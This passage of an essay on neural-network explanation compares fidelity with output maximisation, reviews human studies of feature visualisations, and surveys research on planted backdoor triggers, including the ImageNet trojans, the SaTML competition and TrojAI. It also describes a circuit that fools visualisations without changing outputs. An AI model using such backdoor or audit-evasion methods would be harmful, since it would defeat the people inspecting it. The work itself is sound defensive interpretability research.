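$$B \sqcap \exists to.\big(C \sqcap \exists to.(B \sqcap \exists to.B) \sqcap \exists to.C\big) \sqcap \exists to.A$$

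In words, the node has an A neighbour and a C neighbour. The C neighbour is joined to another C node and to a B node that has a B neighbour. This describes a house seen from one of its middle nodes.

The output search's expressions have a fidelity of about 0.50, which is what a rule that matches no nodes would get, since about half of the B nodes belong to the class. (The calculation evidently covers only B nodes. Over all 15,000 nodes, a rule that matched nothing would get about 0.87.)

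All three expressions require a D neighbour, and D nodes exist only outside the houses. Each house has one edge to the outside, so at most one of its two B nodes can have a D neighbour. If that edge leads to a randomly chosen outside node, that node is a D node only 40% of the time. The expressions can therefore match at most about a fifth of the B nodes in houses.

### Inside a high-scoring expression

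The second expression from the output search describes a B node and sets seven conditions on its neighbours. Six of them only name a type: B twice, C twice, A once and D once (∃to.D). The seventh is longer and requires a D neighbour that is itself joined to a B node and to a C node with an A neighbour.

This expression still contains the house. A B node in a house has an A, a B and a C neighbour, and the expression requires all three. By my count, it accounts for all five nodes of the house. Its explanation accuracy is only 0.63, or 5/(5 + 3), because two D nodes and an A node don't fit the house. The output search therefore found what the network needs to recognise a house but added unrelated conditions.

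Three of the conditions are redundant. The expression requires a C neighbour twice and a B neighbour twice, and ∃to.D follows from the longer condition about a D neighbour. Deleting the redundant conditions would leave the same set of matching nodes, so fidelity could not change. But the graph-building program may add a new node for each one, and the extra nodes can change the class score, so two expressions with the same meaning can get different output scores.

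The length penalty evidently did little to keep the expressions short. As printed, the three expressions from the output search contain 12, 11 and 12 node types, and the limit was 12. The first two from the fidelity search contain 6 and 7. The text and formula subtract the penalty, but the printed pseudocode adds it. If the actual program also added it, the search rewarded length, which would help to explain the long expressions.

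### Why correct descriptions score so low

The short correct description has a fidelity of 0.93 but a class score of only −1.91. The network may still predict "in a house" for the graphs built from this description, because its prediction also depends on the score for "not in a house", which Köhler and Heindorf don't report.

The graphs also leave out parts of the house. The program builds only what an expression requires, and the short description doesn't include the edge between the two C nodes, so the network scores an incomplete house. The description still picks out the right nodes in the data because every real house has that edge. The three correct descriptions get higher scores as they specify more of the house.

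The long description covers roughly as much of the graph around a B node in a house as a two-layer network can use. An ordinary member of the class should therefore score around 2.35, and the top graph from the output search scores about five times as much.

### Removing edges from the top graph

Köhler and Heindorf then removed one kind of edge at a time from the graph that scored 12.52. They expected the score to fall when they removed edges that belong to a house and to rise when they removed the others.

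| Edges removed | Found in a house? | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.52 |
| B–D | No | 5.87 |
| A–B | Yes | 7.75 |
| B–B | Yes | 8.08 |
| B–C | Yes | 9.91 |
| A–D | No | 10.97 |
| A–C | No | 11.67 |
| D–D | No | 12.12 |
| C–D | No | 12.28 |
| A–A | No | 12.52 |
| C–C | Yes | 12.52 |

No removal raised the score. Removing the B–D edges, which never occur within a house, lowered it the most. Köhler and Heindorf conclude that the network learned spurious correlations, meaning it relies on features that happen to accompany the right answer but don't determine it.

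The table shows that the network's score for this graph depends heavily on the B–D edges. The explanation based on correlations is less convincing, because in the data a D neighbour suggests that a B node is *not* in a house. Every B node in the random part has at least three neighbours, each with a 40% chance of being type D. At least 78% of these nodes (1 − 0.6³) should therefore have a D neighbour, compared with at most about 20% of the B nodes in houses. The network is unlikely to have learned from these data that D neighbours indicate a house.

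The constructed graphs may be the cause. If an expression contains only ∃to.D, the program can add a D node whose only neighbour is the B node it started from, whereas D nodes in the data have at least three neighbours. The network may give such graphs high scores because it wasn't trained on any like them. One could test this by attaching extra D nodes with normal surroundings to B nodes in the dataset and checking whether their scores rise.

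No removal raised the score, which is also unsurprising. The search had picked this graph for its high score, so we would expect most changes to lower the score or leave it the same. The test would be more informative if it were run on many graphs, including some the search hadn't selected.

The first expression as printed also seems to contain an error. It requires no A–D or D–D edges, yet removing them changed the score. Using the formula for explanation accuracy, I get 0.56 for the printed expression, but the reported value is 0.45. The second and third expressions match their reported accuracies, so this doesn't affect the comparison between the two searches.

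### Outliers and general behaviour

Köhler and Heindorf conclude that maximising the output identifies outliers, while maximising fidelity explains the network's general behaviour. They therefore consider output maximisation less suitable for global explanations, but still useful for debugging because it can find high scores outside the training data.

The results clearly support the claim that the two objectives can choose very different explanations. The difference must come from causes such as extra nodes that raise the score or graphs unlike the data. It can't come from a choice between several sufficient patterns, as it could with NO₂ and NH₂, because this class has only one pattern.

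The results are weaker evidence that maximising fidelity found the right explanation. Each search scored higher than the other on the measure it was designed to maximise, which shows only that both searches worked. The remaining measure is explanation accuracy, but it compares an expression with the rule that generated the data, and the network may have learned a different rule.

An expression could match the 0.97 fidelity of the three expressions from the fidelity search by describing the houses well, even if the network recognised them in some other way. A rule that identified every house node perfectly would disagree with the network only where the network was wrong, so its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy, which is also 0.97.

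For example, the network could use the absence of D neighbours as evidence for a house. The rule "a B node with no D neighbour" would be right for roughly four in five or more of the B nodes. The logic that Köhler and Heindorf implemented has no "not", so neither search could have returned this rule or combined it with others.

The two searches also differed in two ways, and we can't tell which mattered more. The output search used the size of the class score on constructed graphs, while the fidelity search used yes-or-no answers on nodes from a dataset. To separate them, a third search could have averaged the class scores of the matching nodes in the dataset. If it had also returned expressions with D neighbours, the constructed graphs could not have been the main cause.

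These results come from one artificial dataset and one kind of network. Köhler and Heindorf didn't run XGNN or GNNInterpreter on it, so we don't know whether GNNInterpreter's similarity term would have kept the extra D nodes out. They suggest limiting the number of neighbours and the length of chains in the constructed graphs, which might have a similar effect.

### Later work by the same group

There appears to be no replication or later version of the experiment, and Paderborn University's publication record still lists the paper by Köhler and Heindorf as a preprint. Two later papers from the group are relevant to its conclusions, but neither repeats the comparison.

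In *EDGE*, Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024) tested class expressions on three real datasets. They used two existing programs, CELOE and EvoLearner, to learn the expressions from a network's predictions. These programs use richer logics that include "or" and counting. They measured agreement with the network separately from agreement with the true labels, a useful distinction that the earlier experiment did not make.

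| Dataset | Program | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB (members of a research institute) | CELOE | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| AIFB | EvoLearner | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | CELOE | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| MUTAG | EvoLearner | 0.694 | 0.718 |
| BGS (rock units) | CELOE | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| BGS | EvoLearner | 0.538 | 0.538 |

The fidelity values, in the first column of figures, are all far below the 0.97 of the house experiment. On BGS, the expressions covered over 90% of the nodes the network put in the class, but most of the nodes they matched belonged to the other class. Learning from a network's predictions doesn't guarantee high fidelity, even with a richer logic.

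The two columns are also very close. The programs learned only from the network's answers, yet in two of the six cases the expressions agreed more with the true labels than with the network. For MUTAG, Sapkota and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the data, which researchers often use to test logical methods. On these datasets, an expression learned from a network may describe the data as much as it describes the network.

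Heindorf later returned to output maximisation but restricted the candidates. In *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf (2025) trained a generator on small graphs from the dataset to produce similar ones. They generated 1,536 candidates per dataset, discarded any with connections the dataset doesn't allow, and picked the graph with the highest probability for each class.

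They graded the chosen graphs by their average class probability and by the share of each class's reference motifs they contained. The two grades often ranked the methods differently. On IMDB, a dataset about films, graphs from a version with an older kind of generator had an average probability of 0.999 but contained only 36% of the motifs. Graphs from one version of the new method had a slightly lower probability, 0.976, but contained 91%. On BA-Shapes, the original version of the house dataset, graphs from D4Explainer, another output-maximising method, had a higher probability than those from the new method (0.343 against 0.315) but contained fewer of the motifs (37% against 77%).

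These results show that in other networks, too, a high output can accompany a poor match to the patterns in the data. Das and Heindorf warn that graphs that would never occur in practice can get high scores. But their motif measure has the same limitation as explanation accuracy, because it compares the explanation with the data rather than with what determines the network's output. For the real datasets, the reference motifs are groups of closely connected nodes that an algorithm found in the data, and they aren't known to cause the labels.

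## Should an explanation cover inputs outside the data?

Fidelity is an average over the inputs in a dataset, so two explanations that agree on all of those inputs get the same fidelity, even if they disagree elsewhere. Output maximisation, however, can construct inputs that the dataset lacks. Some of these inputs expose a real fault, such as a harmless pattern that the network confuses with a dangerous one. Others are meaningless extremes that score highly for reasons that don't apply to any input the network will ever receive.

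In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for searching beyond the data. They write that someone who already has a dataset can look directly at how the network handles it, and may learn as much that way as from an explanation method. In their view, explanations are especially valuable for predicting what a network does with unfamiliar inputs. This slightly understates the value of fidelity, since nobody can read thousands of predictions and see the rule behind them. But they are right that no method limited to a dataset can find a failure whose cause is missing from it.

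### GNNInterpreter's evidence on both sides

Wang and Shen give an example of a meaningless extreme. When they removed the similarity term, GNNInterpreter's explanation for the mutagenic class got a much higher class score but lost its NO₂ group. The explanation still shows something true about the network, which gives a very high mutagenic score to a graph without NO₂. This would be a fault if such a graph could ever reach the network. The evidence is limited, because Wang and Shen show only two graphs for each version, and removing the term rarely changed anything in the later replication.

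Wang and Shen found a real fault when they tested the House-X class. House-X is a house of five differently coloured nodes with crossing diagonals. GNNInterpreter's graph for this class had a probability of 1 but did not match the motif. From what the graph and the motif had in common, Wang and Shen guessed that the network was mostly checking whether the orange and red nodes each had three neighbours, not counting the purple node, and whether the green and blue nodes each had four.

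If so, the network should also accept other motifs with the same counts. Wang and Shen found eight such motifs, attached each to the same 5,000 graphs, and recorded the network's outputs. They ran a similar test for the Complete-4 motif.

| Class | Wrong motifs tested | Graphs put in the class, out of 5,000 per wrong motif | Same, for the true motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-X | 8 | 2,749 to 4,403 | 4,990 |
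| Complete-4 | 7 | 2,969 to 3,033 for six motifs, 2 for the seventh | 5,000 |

This network had a test accuracy of 0.9964. The way Wang and Shen built the dataset probably explains why it still made these mistakes. To make graphs for the class without a motif, they attached a motif with one edge missing. Removing an edge from House-X leaves at least one node with too few neighbours, so a network that only counts neighbours would classify these graphs correctly. The eight wrong motifs have the right neighbour counts but connect the nodes differently.

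The same figures show how much fidelity depends on the data. The dataset's own definition, "contains the true House-X motif", can itself serve as an explanation. It matches the network's predictions on at least 99.6% of the test data, because the network is right that often, but on only 41% of the 45,000 graphs in the House-X test. The neighbour-counting rule, which predicts House-X for all 45,000, matches on 70%. These percentages depend on the mix of eight wrong motifs to one right one, but the counting rule would still match more often than the definition if half the graphs contained the true motif.

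But the counting rule only partly explains the network's behaviour. The network rejected about a third of the graphs with wrong House-X motifs, and nearly all of those with the seventh Complete-4 motif, which also had the right counts. Wang and Shen could also compare the generated graph with the true motif, which users rarely have with real data. The high score only suggested the fault as a hypothesis, which they then tested on thousands of other graphs.

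### Triggers planted in an image network

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's faults, so it is hard to measure how well a method finds them. Casper and colleagues dealt with this by planting faults themselves. They took an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset and trained it further on data that included some deliberately mislabelled images. The network learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger was present. Security researchers call such a planted fault a trojan or backdoor. There were 12 triggers, four of each kind:

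| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur → "vizsla" (a breed of dog) | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Casper and colleagues altered about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop unlikely to alert anyone to the 12 planted faults.

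Leaving them out would barely lower fidelity on ordinary photographs either. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 images, of which 20 contain a fork and 30 show a cicada. The network labels about six of the fork images "cicada". An explanation that covers the real cicadas but leaves out forks loses only 0.02 percentage points of fidelity. Its coverage falls to 83%, which a careful reader might notice. The smiley patch would affect neither number, because ordinary photographs don't contain it.

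Casper and colleagues first tried 16 local methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Even when given images that already contained a trigger, most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that construct images, two of them new. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's objective. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options using these images. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

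The best single method, which uses an image generator to make patches that cause the network to misclassify a photograph, led people to the right answer 49% of the time. Images built to excite individual neurons inside the network helped less than images built to raise the class score. No method worked for the style triggers. The combined images gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

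These results show that constructed inputs can reveal faults that ordinary data doesn't contain. But the test was easier than real debugging, because the researchers gave each method the class that had a trigger, and participants chose the trigger from a list instead of naming it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, and that results from 12 triggers and one kind of survey may depend on the details of the design.

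### High scores can hide a trigger

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. The network contained four more triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could look for them by any means. Of the five entries that submitted guesses, two identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

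Prototype Generation, one of the entries that found three triggers, normally builds an image with the highest possible class score. This tended to bury the triggers under the ordinary features of the class, because those features also produce a high score. A picture full of frogs, for example, scores highly for the bullfrog class. The entry switched to an objective based on similarity, but the problem was still visible in its results.

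Two other entries, FEUD and RFLA-Gen2, penalised patches that resembled the target class. GNNInterpreter's similarity term instead rewards graphs for being typical of their class. A typical example helps describe the class, but someone looking for a fault needs an input that gets the class's label without belonging to the class.

Only two entries, RFLA-Gen2 and *TextCAVs* (2024), found all four triggers. TextCAVs turns words into directions in the network's internal representation and measures how strongly each direction affects a class score. A user can test any word without needing a picture of it. The TextCAVs entry automated the search by looking for words that affected the altered network more than a clean one. RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean network for comparison, which someone with a suspect network may not have.

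RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. Across the benchmark and the competition, several methods have helped people find all the patch and object triggers, but people still cannot find the style triggers.

### What the TrojAI programme added

TrojAI was a US government research programme on detecting planted triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its final report, describes trigger inversion, which works backwards from a network to an input that sets off the planted behaviour. The report calls this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger. This supports searching beyond the data, although the detection rounds tested whether a method could detect tampering, not whether people understood the trigger.

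The programme also found that networks can develop similar weaknesses without tampering. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone planted it. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who may be able to exploit either kind of trigger.

Reese and colleagues also give an example of a weakness found within ordinary data. Their teams sorted images by time of day, location and cloud cover, then compared the network's errors inside and outside each group. For the class "military facility", the network performed very differently on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times. This case shows that an average over the data can hide weaknesses that are there, though Casper and colleagues are right that a dataset can't reveal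 a trigger it doesn't contain. To find the hidden weaknesses, the user has to think of the right attributes to check. The analysis was also exploratory and reported the largest difference found over many possible time windows.

Neither approach is a general solution. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because there are so many possible texts.

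### Explanations change with the dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network with two datasets, ADE20k (about 20,000 images) and Pascal (about 10,000). The network classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The explanations use concepts, which here are labelled objects and parts of objects in the images.

Their simplest method is a surrogate that predicts the network's answer from the objects in each image, so it is fitted for fidelity. It gave very different explanations on the two datasets:

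| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The network was the same in both cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the datasets contain. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Another possible cause is that the datasets don't label the same concepts, and a surrogate can't use ice rinks in its explanation if the dataset has no label for them.

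Two further tests showed large differences. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with the concepts they responded to, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The other test compared the directions that represent 32 concepts inside the network. The directions learned from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical. Missing labels can't explain this result, because the test used the same concepts in both datasets.

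Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those in the dataset used to produce them. They recommend choosing a dataset similar to the network's training data. This is sensible for describing how the network normally behaves, but the explanation still won't cover the kinds of input missing from the training data.

### Compromises between the two approaches

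Several methods search beyond the data but keep the search under control.

**Validity rules**, such as those in XGNN, prevent an explanation method from examining inputs that break them. This is a minor limitation for molecules, but it matters more if the network may receive corrupted or forged inputs.

Similarity terms draw the search towards the class average and away from unusual inputs that may reveal a fault. If a class contains several different patterns, the average may not represent any of them well.

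Learned generators imitate real examples more closely. *GIN-Graph* filters its generated graphs by their number of edges per node, and rejects some that the network classifies with near certainty. According to the paper, these rejected graphs highlight potential pitfalls of graph networks. A user who wants a typical example doesn't need them, but someone looking for faults would want to see them.

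**Lists of plausible inputs** narrow the search further. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a defender who tests a set of objects that could serve as triggers. The paper argues that this set can be small because few objects would work in front of a camera without arousing suspicion. However, an attacker may choose an object that the defender didn't think of.

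**Fidelity on wider data** still requires an explanation to predict the network's answers, but adds inputs chosen to differ from the original dataset. Wang and Shen's test of wrong motifs can be used for this.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of small language models still match the originals on unfamiliar structures. The models predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]{})". One simplification compressed part of the model's internal representation to as few as four dimensions. On new sequences with familiar structures, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

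Another simplification made the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time. The simplified model closely matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar structures, and differed only on more deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who had tested only unfamiliar structures would have missed this difference. Even with a wider range of inputs, researchers find only the differences they think to test for, and they also have to decide how much each kind of input should count.

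### Describing usual behaviour and searching for faults

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two aims as one. One aim is to describe the network's usual behaviour. Such a description should account for the inputs the network normally receives, giving more weight to common ones. Fidelity suits this aim if the dataset resembles those inputs. A single strange graph has little place in the description, even if the network really does give it a high score.

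In a search for faults, one confirmed failure can be enough, even on an input that never occurs in the dataset. Constructing inputs makes sense here, and a similarity term or realism filter may remove the very inputs that reveal a fault. But a high score only suggests where a fault may be. The next step is to put the suspected pattern into many ordinary inputs and see whether the network's prediction changes. Wang and Shen did this for House-X, whereas Köhler and Heindorf tested edge removal only on the one graph their search had selected.

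Failure also means different things for a description and a search. A description with low fidelity on suitable data is a poor one, but when a search finds no fault, the network may still have one, as the style triggers show. A readable copy of the network doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if researchers find no sign of deception in a simplified stand-in for a model, they can't conclude that the original is safe.

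The importance of gaps in a dataset depends on where the network's future inputs come from. If a laboratory will keep testing the same kinds of molecules, high-scoring graphs that no chemist could make matter little in practice. A face-recognition system at a locked door must also handle people who choose what to wear in front of the camera, and an explanation's high fidelity on ordinary photographs is little evidence that it covers the ways they could fool the system.

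## Do high-scoring inputs help people predict an image network?

A computer can check a rule by applying it to new inputs. It can't do this with a picture that maximises a network's output, so a person has to interpret the picture and predict how the network will respond to other inputs. Several research groups have run this test with image networks. It comes close to measuring the picture's fidelity, with the person's predictions taking the place of the rule's.

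Most of these studies explain single units inside the network rather than whole classes. A unit here is usually a feature map, which responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. Its activation is the average response over all positions, and researchers maximise this average as they would a class score.

### Building the image

The pixel search that Simonyan and colleagues used for class scores also works for a unit's activation $f$. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each change to the image $x$ as

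$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. After many steps, the search usually reaches an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image might score higher.

Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares its fine-grained patterns to those in adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. The noise may be because nothing in the formula rewards neighbouring pixels for forming a shape. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a tiny change to each value raises the activation by 0.0001, the changes together could raise it by about 15 without producing anything a person would recognise.

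Most methods therefore add constraints. *SALVE* (2025) penalises extreme pixel values and total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so speckled images score worse. It also transforms the image at random during the search, so a pattern that works only at one exact position loses its effect when the image shifts by a few pixels.

Other methods search only among images that a learned generator can produce. The results look more like photographs, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If a generator can draw only whole dogs, for example, its picture for a unit that responds to ears will show a whole dog. Penalties can also mislead, because a smoothness penalty may remove a fine texture that a unit responds to.

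### Choosing between two photographs

An alternative to synthetic images is to show people the photographs from a dataset that activate the unit most. These also maximise the unit's output, but only among real images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used such photographs as a simple baseline to compare with synthetic images, which they made with a widely used method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017.

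In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the feature map's activation range, and had to choose the one that would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Images shown as explanation | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
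|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One high | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, since participants who saw no explanation performed close to chance. But participants did better with photographs in every arrangement the researchers tried. In the first experiment, those who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

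Neither participants' inexperience nor the choice of units explains why the synthetic images didn't help more. Participants who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Units that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret gave only slightly higher accuracy than random units, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is a good answer if the aim is to describe the network's usual behaviour, but the experiment can't show which kind of image better predicts responses to unusual inputs.

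The accuracies are also higher than they would be on typical photographs, because the two choices came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. A participant could score 92% without knowing how the unit responds to images in between, which a measure of fidelity on a whole dataset would include.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In support of synthetic images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces too, so it is hard to tell from them which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might show only eyes.

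In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

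The study involved 323 people online. The main comparison had 50 people in each of five groups, and each person completed 18 main trials. The groups differed only in the images they saw as explanations:

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

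All the explanations helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. People given no explanation were right 60% of the time, and those given synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Always choosing the copy whose main object was still visible would have been right about 63% of the time.

The result counts against the claim about causes, because synthetic images should have had their greatest advantage here. It is weaker evidence that synthetic images contain no causal information, since the task may have been too hard for any explanation to make much difference. Even the two lead researchers, who knew how the task worked, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The patch also had a fixed size and shape, so it often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects of the two patches differed more.

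Photographs helped participants much more than synthetic images in the first study's task, but about as much in the second's. The difference between the tasks explains this better than the difference between the participants, because photographs again helped more when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first task online with some of the original units.

A later experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the covering task with 174 participants and three networks. Both the type of visualisation and the network affected how often people chose correctly. But the comparison included people who saw no visualisation, so the overall effect of visualisation type doesn't establish that one method of making synthetic images is better than another.

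### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants choosing between two photographs can sometimes pick the right one by ruling out the photograph that resembles the low-activation examples, without understanding what the unit responds to.

Researchers measured a baseline for each network by replacing the high-activation examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, with 83% accuracy against 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own.

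The accuracies that Borowski and colleagues reported may therefore overstate what people understood. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because photographs also did better when participants saw only high-activation examples.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the unit to respond, or described in words what it responds to. The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about six networks. In the clicking task, a score of 50 means the chosen spot had average activation, and 100 means it had the highest. Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, an older network. Yet participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's units, so an explanation can seem clear without helping people predict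 much.

These results don't settle whether synthetic images help, because every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the unit responded in each. But they provide a better test for future comparisons.

### Changing the picture but not the answers

People might make poor predictions because they misread the synthetic images, or because the images are unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show that the second is possible by altering a network so that its synthetic images changed completely while its outputs on ordinary images stayed almost the same.

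Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three further units then combine the signals:

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For example, if $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 8$, then for a photograph $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 0, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit. A search for the image that maximises $A$ starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so it produces an image of a doughnut, although $A$ responds only to feathers in real images.

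Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, the network used in the first two human experiments, with a circuit of this kind. They could make the maximised picture for one unit look like another unit's, or like the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the altered network gave the same answer as the original on 99.49% of the standard test images. Any rule's fidelity on those images could therefore differ by at most about half a percentage point between the two networks, even though their maximised pictures are completely different.

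A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images usually activating units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds its natural range. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

This tampering is almost the reverse of a planted trigger, since it changes what a search for high scores finds without changing the network's answers. It requires access to the network, and an auditor who knew the trick could look for it. Geirhos and colleagues present it mainly as a proof of concept. They also note that other researchers have manipulated which photographs activate a unit most, so photographs aren't a complete safeguard.

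### Do photographs and synthetic images activate the same units?

The human experiments used unmodified networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an ordinary Inception-V1. They made ten synthetic images for each of ten random classes. At every layer, they compared the units these images activated with the units activated by photographs of the same class.

The similarity scores are scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

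This doesn't seem to happen just because images come from an unfamiliar source. The comparison also included photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained none of the network's classes. In most layers, these photographs were still much more similar to others of the same class than the synthetic images were to photographs of their class.

Geirhos and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. A picture that isolated the cause of a response would leave out the sofas and lawns that photographs of cats often share, and that alone would lower the similarity. But it is hard to see why a good picture of a cat would activate so few of the same middle-layer units as photographs do, since those units respond to textures and parts of objects. The test covered only one network, one method and units for whole classes.

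Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation, either. A realistic picture of a cow in a field could pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

### What a maximum can't tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits on what anyone can learn from high-scoring and low-scoring inputs. They consider how accurately a person could predict a unit's activation on another input if they knew which inputs give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two activations are.

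Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that no other method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, unless more is known about the unit.

The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes. In a simple case, the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the activation is lowest (0) at $x = 0$ and highest (1) at $x = 1$. One function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1. The other starts climbing at $x = 0$, reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$, and stays there. At $x = 0.5$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The person has seen the same extremes for both, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. The person also can't tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

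The same limit holds for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise or only fall. Of the types of function studied, only constants and straight-line functions of a single number have extremes that are always enough to predict every other value, and an image network is neither.

The highest-scoring input doesn't show where the class boundary lies. Both functions have the same highest-scoring input, but if the network assigns the class to every input that scores above 0.5, the first function puts a quarter of the inputs in the class and the second puts three-quarters.

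However, this is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee, but people may still predict well if trained networks tend to behave as they expect. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is consistent with the theorem, and they leave open how often training produces the difficult cases. The theorem also can't explain why photographs worked better, because Geirhos and colleagues say that it extends to the highest-scoring images in a dataset.

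### Settling for less than the maximum

Some recent methods try to avoid these problems by no longer maximising activation. VITAL builds an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference images. To visualise a class, it uses random photographs from that class as references. An image crowded with repeated eyes would produce too many high activations to match those photographs.

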